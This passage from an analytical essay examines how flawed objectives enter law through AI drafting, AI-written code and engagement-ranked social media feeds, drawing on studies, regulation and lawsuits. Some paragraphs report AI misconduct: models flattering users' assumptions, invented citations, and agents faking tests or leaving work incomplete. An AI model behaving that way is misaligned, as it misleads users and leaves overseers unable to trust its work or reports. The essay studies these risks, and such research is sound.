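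Cooper also objected to the policy itself, because Congress had meant to fund a range of evidence-based strategies, not just abstinence. Officials had chosen that objective openly, and correct citations would not have changed it. The court intervened within about two months, but by then the department had canceled 53 of 66 active grants. Cooper did not reinstate the terminated grants, worth about $67 million, according to Common Dreams' *Federal Judge Blocks Trump and RFK Effort to Get More Teens Pregnant*.

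In 2025, Deloitte refunded part of its fee for an Australian government report on automated welfare penalties after a researcher found invented references and a made-up quotation from a judge. The Associated Press reported that the government replaced the report with a corrected version with the same recommendations. Errors like these can be corrected without anyone reconsidering what a policy is for.

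Biases and flawed objectives are harder to trace to a model. Ascher describes two tendencies that could produce them. Models learn from what people have written, so the way people have discussed a problem may shape what a model proposes. Models also tend to tell users what they want to hear, and in a long conversation they may treat the user's assumptions as settled. Training could therefore give drafts from many ministries the same slant, while the tendency to agree makes each draft favor the views of whoever requested it.

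At the benefits agency, the second tendency may matter more, because the flaw would come mostly from the staff asking for something they could measure. Real governments have already set crude targets for AI-assisted rulemaking without a model prompting them to. ProPublica describes a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting project, which proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A model could meet that target and still remove rules that people want.

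A model's leanings matter most when the request leaves choices to the drafter. If the staff asked only for "an audit standard for a benefits agency," the drafter would have to decide which errors count. A human might ask the minister, or might copy another agency's standard without thinking. A model would probably use whatever criteria were common in its training text.

### Whether models move the people who write with them

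Experiments give some reason to doubt that drafters would recognize and remove the bias in a language model's draft. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others used an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had set up to favor one side. Five hundred independent judges rated the opinions in the posts. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that it was good for society, and an assistant that favored the other side had a similar effect in the opposite direction. Participants' answers to a later survey also shifted, so the assistant had affected more than their wording.

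In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether people could resist an assistant's influence if they knew it was biased. The 2,582 participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty while an assistant offered biased ways to finish their sentences. Their attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most did not notice the bias. Neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterward reduced the shift. The assistant also changed attitudes more than reading similar suggestions as ordinary text did, which suggests that something about writing with the assistant adds to the effect.

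Jillian Fisher and colleagues tested tasks closer to government work in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025). They asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to form opinions on unfamiliar political topics and to divide a city budget among services such as education and public safety. Participants could discuss the choices with a chatbot that was neutral, liberal-leaning or conservative-leaning. Those with a liberal or conservative chatbot moved toward its position, even when it opposed their own party's. People who knew more about AI seemed to be affected somewhat less.

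These results show that a model's leanings can influence what people write, and even how they decide to spend money, while they remain free to ignore the model. It is less clear how far the results apply to legislation. The researchers slanted the models on purpose, and the participants were mostly writing or deciding quickly, about matters for which they had no responsibility. A legislative lawyer works for weeks with colleagues who may disagree with her and with the model. But she may accept a whole draft from a model instead of a few suggested words. A slant in an audit standard may also be harder to notice than an opinion about the death penalty, because the standard looks technical.

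Nobody has yet shown that a language model introduced an objective into an enacted law. The first condition, that AI shapes the arrangement, clearly holds for at least one ordinance and probably for parts of many official documents. The second condition is that the arrangement serves an objective people don't want, and the evidence that language models have caused this is indirect.

The lack of a proven case is only modest reassurance, because a case would be hard to detect. American agencies buy much of their AI from private contractors. The Center for Progressive Reform cites SweetREX, a tool that the housing department and the consumer finance regulator have used in regulatory decisions. It warns that the openness required in rulemaking conflicts with the secrecy allowed in commercial purchasing. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, argues that the usual purchasing rules are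 poorly suited to making companies disclose training data or audit logs. A court could then see the rule and the agency's reasons for it, but not learn why the model suggested it.

### The case for letting AI draft

The essay in Schneier on Security defends AI-drafted law while taking its risks seriously. People make mistakes in laws too. A single typo in a 900-page act nearly brought down the American health care reforms in 2015, before the Supreme Court excused it. The essay also suggests that Rosário's use of ChatGPT to find a solution to a local problem was a good use of the technology, apart from his failure to disclose it.

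AI could also make laws fit people's circumstances better, because it can research and draft provisions for dozens or even thousands of special cases. A benefits law written this way might provide for a widow who never claimed her supplement, whom a simpler law would overlook. AI could help legislators listen to the public as well, and the essay cites experiments with this in Kentucky, Scotland and Taiwan, among other places.

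The same ability could help powerful people hide what they want. The political scientist Amy McKay uses the term "microlegislation" for small provisions that favor a special interest and may go unnoticed until they take effect. AI could produce many more of them. The essay is mainly concerned with the people who direct the model, as in the political view, and not with the model's own aims.

More detailed laws would also be harder to check for unintended faults. A rule with ten yes-or-no conditions can sort claimants into 1,024 groups, and a lawyer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 170 hours to check the rule. AI could check it faster, preferably using a different model from the one that drafted it. Whether special cases help or hurt claimants would depend partly on whether the agency tested the rule on real households before adopting it.

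### A comparison of drafts

An experiment could test whether models introduce flawed objectives more often than human drafters. Officials would first write down, in confidence, what they wanted a set of rules to achieve. Experienced drafters would receive a shorter brief, like those busy ministries give, and write the rules either alone or with a model. Judges who didn't know whether a model had been used would identify the behavior each draft rewarded and compare it with what the officials wanted.

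The experiment would need to be fairly large. With the usual statistical standards, the number of drafts required in each group is about

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of flawed drafts in the two groups. To distinguish a rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent, researchers would need about 196 drafts from each. That is expensive but not impossible, since a draft could be as short as an audit standard.

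A third group could work with the model and the officials' full statement of aims. If their drafts were much better, vague instructions would account for most of the faults, and ministries could easily correct this. A fourth group could use a different model. If the two models left different gaps, ministries could catch faults by comparing their drafts, but if both left out underpayments, the comparison would falsely reassure them. The researchers should also send all the drafts through ordinary legal review, because a fault that lawyers reliably remove does no harm.

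If people working alone wrote flawed objectives just as often, AI would still matter because it produces many drafts quickly, but not because it had aims of its own. For real laws, governments could make a simpler comparison by keeping the prompts, the model's first draft and every later version. Anyone who later found a flaw in an audit standard could then see whether the minister asked for it, the model introduced it or a lawyer added it.

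## AI-written code: how much there is and whether people can maintain it

Language models probably write a much larger share of new software than of new law. At the benefits agency, the eligibility rules take effect through code, so a minister who wants to change them needs someone who can find the right lines and knows what else depends on them. If models write most new software and people stop keeping track of how it works, there may be nobody who understands it well enough to correct it.

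### How much code AI writes

In October 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI created more than a quarter of the company's new code, according to Fortune. By April 2026 Google put the share at 75 percent. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. OpenAI has reported a share of at least 75 percent, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026).

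These companies are reporting on themselves, and all of them sell AI coding tools. Google reports a share of new code, while Anthropic reports a share of merged code, meaning code that has been added to the shared version of a program. Neither figure measures how much of the code people understood, because code can count as "AI-written" whether a programmer specified every function in detail or asked for a finished program in a single sentence.

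AI can write most of an organization's new code and still have written only a small share of all the code in use. If an organization with ten million lines adds another million in a year, and AI writes 75 percent of the addition, AI has written about 7 percent of the total. AI's share of the total rises faster where software grows faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. Over that period, the share of changes the company labeled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90 percent.

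### Faults that stay in the code

As AI writes more code, what happens to the faults in that code matters more. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked for technical debt, the future cost of shortcuts and defects left in software. It covered 302,600 commits, or saved changes, from 6,299 fairly popular public code repositories on GitHub. Each commit carried an explicit sign of one of five AI coding assistants. The researchers used static analysis, which checks code without running it, on the versions just before and just after each commit. They counted an issue as introduced by the commit only if it was new and on a line the commit had changed.

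They found 484,366 issues of three kinds:

| Kind of issue | Share | Example | Balance of AI commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell, which makes code harder to maintain | 89.3% | A program silently ignores every error when it loads a file | Fixed slightly more than they introduced |
| Correctness issue | 6.0% | A program uses a variable that nobody defined | Introduced more than they fixed |
| Security issue | 4.7% | A program builds a database query from whatever name a user supplies | Introduced about 1.5 times as many as they fixed |

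Only about 9 percent of the commits introduced any issue, but those that did averaged 17.5 issues each. The share of commits that introduced issues ranged from 7.5 percent for GitHub Copilot to 14.8 percent for Gemini. Code smells were the most common kind of issue for all five assistants.

The researchers then searched for each issue in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 issues they could track, 105,364 (22.7 percent) were still there. Within hours, a developer on one project had removed code that hid loading errors. An undefined variable in another project lasted 42 days. In December 2024, an AI agent added a request to an outside service without setting a time limit, and the request still had no limit when the researchers checked.

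Older issues were about as likely to remain as newer ones. Among issues less than three months old, 21.3 percent survived, and among those more than nine months old, 22.8 percent. Steady removal would look very different. If it left 21.3 percent after six weeks, it would leave about

0.213⁶ ≈ 0.0001

after nine months, or one issue in ten thousand. Developers may therefore remove most faults early and leave the rest alone for a long time. But the older and newer issues may also come from different projects and tools, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular issue has become harder to remove.

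Liu and colleagues had no baseline of human-written code, because programmers can use AI without leaving a trace and the researchers couldn't reliably identify commits that people wrote alone. The 22.7 percent therefore doesn't show that AI-written faults last longer than human ones, and earlier research they cite found that code smells in human-written software also linger. They counted an issue as gone if somebody deleted or rewrote the whole file, even for an unrelated reason. The count also contains errors, since a manual check of 99 reported issues found that about 86 percent were real and that the program had judged survival correctly for about 85 percent.

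Without a baseline, an issue's survival shows only that it is still in the code. It may remain because it does no harm, as with an unused variable, or because nobody has noticed it, as can happen with a security flaw. Evidence of entrenchment would have to come from faults that developers knew about and wanted to remove but found too much work to fix.

A planned study, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), could supply the comparison with human code. The researchers will take problems that human programmers fixed before 2021, restore the code to its state before each fix, and have AI agents fix the same problems without seeing the human solutions. They will then compare the technical debt in the two sets of fixes and how quickly it builds up from one release to the next. They have published the design but no results yet.

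### More code and more complicated code

An earlier study, also with Hao He as lead author, does have a comparison group. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 GitHub repositories that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor with 1,380 similar ones that did not. Most of the adopters began between August 2024 and March 2025, and the researchers followed them until August 2025. They subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change among adopters. If warnings rose by 50 in a project that adopted Cursor and by 20 in a similar one over the same months, they would attribute 30 of the 50 to Cursor.

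In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Static analysis warnings rose by 30 percent, and code complexity, an estimate of how hard code is for a person to follow, rose by 42 percent. Both stayed up.

Much of the increase came from having more code. When the researchers accounted for project size, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was about 9 percent higher. A larger program can still be harder to maintain, even if its individual lines are no worse.

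The researchers also found that greater complexity slowed later development. But complexity would have had to rise about threefold to cancel out Cursor's effect on speed, and it rose much less than that. They suspect that many developers tried the tool, became frustrated and used it less. The projects were open-source, half had three or fewer contributors, and the AI models available in 2024 and early 2025 were much weaker than today's.

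### Another programmer takes over

Warnings and complexity scores suggest that later work will be harder, but having somebody else do that work is a more direct test. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, either with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of the resulting programs at random and extended it without AI.

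Developers who took over AI-assisted code needed a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 for those who took over code written without AI. The difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.56), and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code. Code quality after the second phase did not differ significantly either.

These results count against the idea that using an AI assistant always makes code harder for the next programmer to maintain. They are weaker evidence that it makes no difference. The researchers had wanted 128 people in the second phase, and with 75 they had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the completion times were their own estimates.

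The experiment also took place between October 2024 and January 2025. Participants with AI mostly used tools such as GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and no participant gave the whole task to an autonomous agent. A typical participant with AI added about 120 lines in the first phase, which the next developer could read in full in an afternoon. Liu and colleagues give the example of a public project to which Claude added half a million lines within a few weeks, more than anyone could read in an afternoon.

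According to Borg and colleagues, previous studies of AI-assisted programming had not had a second person follow up on the code. The study by Liu and colleagues and the Cursor study instead inferred maintainability from properties of the code. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026) reviewed 24 studies and found both improvements and risks for correctness, security, maintainability and complexity. It describes the evidence as fragmented because the studies use different tasks, data and measures. A project with many warnings may be hard to maintain, but very little research has checked this by watching people maintain AI-written code.

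### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Even well-written code can become a problem if nobody has time to read it. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the shared code. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, when the company had access to models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6.

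Output nearly doubled by April 2026. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with experience. The researchers are confident that AI caused much of the increase, but they are not sure exactly how much, because developers chose when to start. The gain barely appeared in the company's oldest repositories, so governments that run decades-old benefits software might gain less than a technology company.

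The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled, so a reviewer working the same hours would have half as much time for each. The added requests were larger, too. Within months, automated review covered more of the changes than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without leaving a comment.

But developers did not undo changes more often, or make more fixes after merging. This suggests that ordinary bugs did not increase, and automated reviewers may have caught what busy people missed. It is weaker evidence that people understood the code, because developers only undo a change after somebody notices a problem. The company's target was also a proxy objective, because the count of merged requests showed the faster output but not that people were checking less of it.

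Public projects show a similar strain. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 percent of the merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Both findings can be true, since many changes may be merged unread while those that people review take more work. Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers of leading open-source AI projects left fewer comments per line as the amount of code grew.

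Few comments may mean that a change was clear, so tests of comprehension are more informative. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments from 2026 by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. The loss of understanding might be much smaller for an expert who uses AI on a system she knows well.

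People who build AI systems also describe becoming less familiar with their own code. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Another researcher at the company said they had little choice but to have one copy of a model read what another copy had produced. That could work well for finding bugs, except those that both copies are prone to miss.

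Bodkin and colleagues propose regular audits of what people understand. An independent auditor would choose a piece of work, and the people responsible would have to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, development of that piece would stop until they could. The proposal is for AI companies, but a ministry could ask the same of a contractor before accepting new benefits software.

### Tidy code with a wrong objective

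Most of this evidence is about whether code is messy. It doesn't show whether a program pays everyone correctly or is built to recover as much money as possible.

| | Software aims at correct payments | Software aims at recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| **Tidy code** | Claimants get what they are owed, and upkeep is cheap | Automated checks find nothing wrong, but the code is easy to change once somebody objects |
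| **Messy code** | Upkeep is expensive, and bugs cause some wrong payments | People struggle both to notice the objective and to remove it |

At the benefits agency, the wrong objective might be written in ten clear lines of code that rank claims by how much money the agency can expect to recover. Static analysis would report no problems, because the variables are defined, the errors are handled and the database is secure. The code would also pass a test based on the audit standard. A programmer could write a rule like Colorado's unauthorized Medicaid limit for cancer patients in clean code, and only somebody who compared it with the law would see that it was wrong.

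The studies of messy code are therefore mainly relevant to whether people could find and remove a fault, and much less to whether AI gives software the wrong objective in the first place. Complicated code makes a fault harder to reverse, because somebody has to work out what each part does before changing it. AI may make this easier, and companies already use it to move old programs to newer languages, but the new program can keep the old objective.

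Bodkin and colleagues offer some evidence closer to the question of objectives, citing cases in which AI agents left work incomplete or faked tests. An agent that fakes a test is pursuing a proxy, a passing test, instead of working software. They also warn that developers who don't read AI output carefully may miss a mistake in the requirements themselves. Many of these faults are discovered when the program fails, but the agency's software would not fail in any obvious way, because it would recover money just as its specification required.

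### A trial with a planted objective

Researchers could adapt the experiment by Borg and colleagues to test whether people can correct a wrong objective in AI-written code. Programmers would build a small benefits system, half of them with current AI agents and half without. Their specification would include the recovery standard, and every program would have to pass the same tests. The researchers would then give each program to a new developer, along with the law on correct payment.

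The new developer would first do a routine job, such as adding a new type of household. The researchers would record whether she noticed, without a hint, the conflict with the law. Next, they would ask her to explain, without AI, what the program rewards. Finally, they would tell her about the fault and measure how long she took to remove it and whether any trace remained. During the routine job and the repair, some developers should work with AI, as most now would, and others without it.

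If 60 percent of developers noticed the fault in human-written programs and 40 percent noticed it in AI-written ones, researchers would need about 190 developers, 95 in each group, to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards. About a third of the people who signed up for Borg and colleagues' experiment completed their task. At that rate, the second phase alone would need about 565 volunteers, and more if the researchers also wanted to compare developers who used AI with those who didn't.

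The programs would also have to be too long to read in one sitting, because almost everyone might find the ten lines that rank claims in a short program. If developers still found those lines in a program of 50,000 lines and removed them within a day, the amount of AI-written code would be a much weaker reason to expect wrong objectives to last. If most developers finished the routine job and left the ranking in place, the program would keep the objective after each update.

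## Recommender systems that optimize for engagement

Most social media feeds favor *engagement*, meaning the clicks, replies, shares and viewing time that a post attracts, as a proxy for what users want to see. The companies chose this proxy and could replace it, and people have complained about it for years. If it has lasted anyway, the reason can't be that nobody noticed it, as it could be at the benefits agency, where a programmer who takes over the software may never notice what it rewards.

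### How a feed is ranked

When someone opens an app, the software gathers a large pool of posts it could show. For each one, a machine learning model trained on past behavior predicts how likely this user is to react in various ways. Twitter's system made ten such predictions in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included the chances that the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. The software multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

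$$S = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $S$ is the post's score, $p_i$ is the predicted chance of reaction $i$, and $w_i$ is the weight the company gives that reaction. Posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose, with invented figures, that two posts compete for first place:

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Chance of two minutes' viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neighbor bakes bread | 30% | 2% | 20% |
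| A stranger rants about parking | 20% | 10% | 10% |

Suppose a click has a weight of 1, while a reply and two minutes of viewing each have a weight of 2. The bread post scores 0.30 + 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.74 and the rant scores 0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.60, so the bread post ranks first. If the company raises the weight on replies to 10, the bread post scores 0.90 and the rant scores 1.40. The rant ranks first at any reply weight above 3.75, even though the user's tastes and the posts haven't changed.

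In 2023, Twitter published the weights its recommender gave to predicted user actions. A reply counted 13.5, a like 0.5, and a report of the post −369. According to the accompanying notes, the company adjusted the weights from time to time to improve its platform metrics. Companies usually do this with A/B tests, in which they give a new version to some randomly chosen users and compare their behavior with everyone else's. If a heavier weight on replies brings people back more often, it will probably become the default.

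A feed therefore has two objectives. One is the score that determines which post a user sees next, which an engineer can rewrite in a day. The other is the test of success the company uses to choose that score, and changing that test means changing what the business counts as a good result.

### Whether people want what they engage with

Milli and colleagues directly tested whether engagement is a good proxy for what users want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from, and said for each tweet whether they wanted to see more like it.

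Differences here are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much ratings normally vary. Ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD) than tweets from the chronological feed. People still liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall (0.06 SD). The ranking did worse than the chronological feed only for political tweets, by 0.18 SD. If ratings followed a bell curve, a random political tweet from the chronological feed would be rated higher than one from the ranked feed about 55 times in 100.

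That is a real but modest fault. Engagement was a tolerable guide to what these users wanted, and it failed mainly on politics. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so a company that judged its success by time spent would have seen no problem.

Milli and colleagues also reranked each participant's tweets by what the participant said they wanted. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility toward the reader's own group fell, while hostility toward the other group stayed about the same. Ranking by a better measure of what individuals want might therefore leave some of the social harm. However, the study had only about twenty tweets per person to rerank, and half of them came from the engagement ranking. Its participants were younger and more Democratic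 than Twitter users overall, and it covered only one point in time.

### Experiments on feeds

It is harder to establish that ranking changes people than that it changes what they see. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Users spent less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related experiments on Facebook that removed reshared posts or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on attitudes.

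Critics disputed what these results meant. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the experiment may have compared the chronological feed with a ranked feed that had less misinformation than usual. Milli and colleagues argue that giving some people a new feed doesn't change what everyone else writes. If politicians and publishers have learned from ranking to write provocative posts, users with a chronological feed will still see them.

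Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) raised a third objection in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, that switching an algorithm off may not reverse the effect of switching it on. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became more engaged and moved toward conservative positions. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected how much people disliked the other party.

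The researchers' explanation is that the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. If so, part of the algorithm's effect persists after someone turns it off. But the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and only 1,206 participants had started on the chronological one. People who seek out a chronological feed may respond differently from those who accept the default.

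Other researchers have changed how feeds are ranked instead of removing the ranking. In 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts lower in X feeds. After ten days, participants' feelings toward the two parties were about 2 degrees closer together on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people saw either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable.

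Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in feelings by about 1.5 degrees. Participants spent 0.37 minutes a day less on Facebook and 0.2 less on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and their well-being and knowledge of the news did not change. If none of the study's ten main outcomes had truly changed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of at least one passing the usual 5 percent threshold. Three passed, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the effect on polarization is small and only just significant.

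The extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what people chose to post. The researchers expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such a ranking, because people would adapt their posts to it. That is plausible, but only a platform could test it.

### How companies have changed the objective

Companies have replaced their ranking objectives several times. YouTube once recommended videos based largely on predicted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails. In 2012 it switched to watch time. Cristos Goodrow, who led engineering for its recommendations, later wrote that views immediately fell by 20 percent and that the company kept the change anyway. But people can watch a video for a long time and regret it, so YouTube began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. It counted time spent on videos that earned four or five stars as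 "valued watch time." Most viewers never answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings.

YouTube noticed that its proxy was faulty and replaced it despite a visible loss, then noticed that the replacement was faulty too. Critics of the gradual disempowerment argument expect institutions to behave this way. But outsiders can't tell how much weight YouTube gives predicted satisfaction when it conflicts with watch time.

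Facebook's revision went less smoothly. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that the feed would favor "meaningful social interactions," because passive scrolling seemed to be bad for people. Internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* reported on in 2021 showed that the company gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty. The new objective was meant to correct the old one, but it also rewarded angry arguments, because they produce many long comments.

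Political parties noticed the change, and according to the same documents, one Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50 to 80 percent negative as a result. Facebook's own researchers warned about such effects. In 2020, staff proposed removing a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of resharing. An internal memo recorded that Zuckerberg was unwilling to do so broadly if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, the same proxy that the proposal was meant to fix.

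Facebook did fix some of the faults in its ranking system. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero. According to documents the *Washington Post* described, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity didn't fall. For about three years Facebook had counted an angry reaction for more than a like, which was apparently unnecessary to keep users active. In 2021 it also began to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

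### Verdicts, settlements and regulation

Since then, most of the pressure for change has come from outside. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had broken this law with features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and a highly personalized recommender system (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). In July it reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook.

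A further finding against TikTok, in November, was about its ranking and "rabbit holes," in which someone who watches videos about sadness or weight loss gets more and more of them. The Commission found that the algorithm put viewing time ahead of users' stated wish to see less of something. Officials said EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). One official described the investigation as "addressing a business model." The Commission's suggested remedies amount to changes in the scoring formula. TikTok could stop using viewing time as a signal and give more weight to what users explicitly ask for, according to Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations*. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally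 inaccurate," according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*.

None of these findings is final, though the investigation of TikTok began in February 2024. The Commission has reached 20 preliminary findings under the act but fined only three companies, none of them TikTok or Meta, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*.

In the United States, juries acted first. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing products that harmed a young woman who had used them since childhood, and awarded her $6 million, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. American law shields platforms from liability for what users post, so the judge told jurors to ignore the content she saw. Her lawyers focused on design features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, according to Hindustan Times'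 *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that the judge upheld the verdict in June. Both companies appealed.

In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by a large group of states, subject to a judge's approval. According to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026), users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. They could also choose a feed without personalized recommendations. The announced terms don't require Meta to change how it ranks adults' feeds.

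In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict personalized feeds, which the laws call "addictive feeds", for minors unless a parent consents. Companies have challenged California's law as a violation of free speech, but in 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it. These laws go further than the settlement because they change the default instead of offering an alternative.

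### What kept engagement in place

Technical dependence explains little of this entrenchment. Academics used a browser extension to reorder feeds on three large platforms for months without the companies' help, and Facebook stopped rewarding anger just by changing a number. Some obstacles to change lie outside the software, since publishers and political parties have adapted to the ranking and users follow many accounts it suggested. But they can adapt again, as the Polish party did.

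Ease of measurement explains more of why platforms optimize for engagement. A platform records how long a user watches every video, but it rarely learns what she thought of it. If she watches 200 videos a day and answers one survey a week, the platform collects 1,400 viewing times for each stated opinion. YouTube works around this by predicting ratings. Platforms can also use language models to evaluate the text of a post before anyone has clicked on it, as most of the alternative rankings in Stray and colleagues' experiment did. But better information won't help if a company gives it little weight. TikTok already has a "not interested" button, and the Commission complains that pressing it has too little effect.

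Revenue is the more obvious reason, since people who stay longer see more advertisements. Meta earned $201 billion in 2025 (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). A different ranking that reduced that by 1 percent would cost it about $2 billion a year, more than the settlement's average annual payment of $1.7 billion. A company could reasonably decide that paying a settlement is cheaper than changing its ranking. But some changes seem to cost nothing. Activity on Facebook held up without the weight on anger, and people used X slightly more with the alternative rankings. Those results suggest that companies keep some faults for longer than their profits require, perhaps because they need evidence that a change won't reduce engagement before they try it widely.

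Competition helps explain that caution, and the settlement contains unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. The default limit for minors would fall from two hours to one if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agreed to similar steps. Meta put the total payment at about $18 billion and said that $5.3 billion of it depended on similar measures and payments by TikTok and YouTube (Ashalem de Andres and Alacaci, 2026, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B to settle social media addiction*). A company that expected to lose no users to its rivals would have little reason to negotiate such terms. But Meta also has an interest in making its rivals pay, so the terms don't show how many users it would lose.

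Ranked feeds may also persist because most users prefer them. The Digital Services Act gives everyone in the EU the option of a feed without personalization, but only 0.2 percent of TikTok users choose it, according to an official quoted in mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026). An internal document at Meta's trial showed that 1.8 percent of teenagers used Instagram's "Take a Break" feature, according to the National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation*. By contrast, 24 percent of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment were already using X's chronological feed, which was available in a tab beside the ranked one. People may use an alternative more when it is easy to find and shows accounts they chose to follow. Low use is therefore weak evidence that users are content with the ranked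 feed, but it does mean that a legal right to another feed changes little.

### How entrenched is it?

The case for entrenchment is that engagement has remained the main target through more than a decade of criticism and several redesigns. YouTube switched from optimizing for clicks to watch time, and then added surveys. Facebook shifted from passive attention to comments, and later reduced the weight it gave to angry reactions. Each time, the company corrected one signal but kept judging new versions by whether people used the product more. That test is the objective that has lasted, and it is harder to see than the ranking score and harder for a court to describe in an order.

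The case against entrenchment is nearly as strong. Companies gave up proxies that they knew were bad, sometimes at a cost. Nearly five years passed between the leak of Facebook's documents and the settlement with the states, but courts and regulators are now demanding changes to the design itself. Fifteen years is also a short time, and nobody has shown that engagement ranking would survive a law that banned it. The fault that Milli and colleagues measured was small for most tweets, which would help explain why users have tolerated it.

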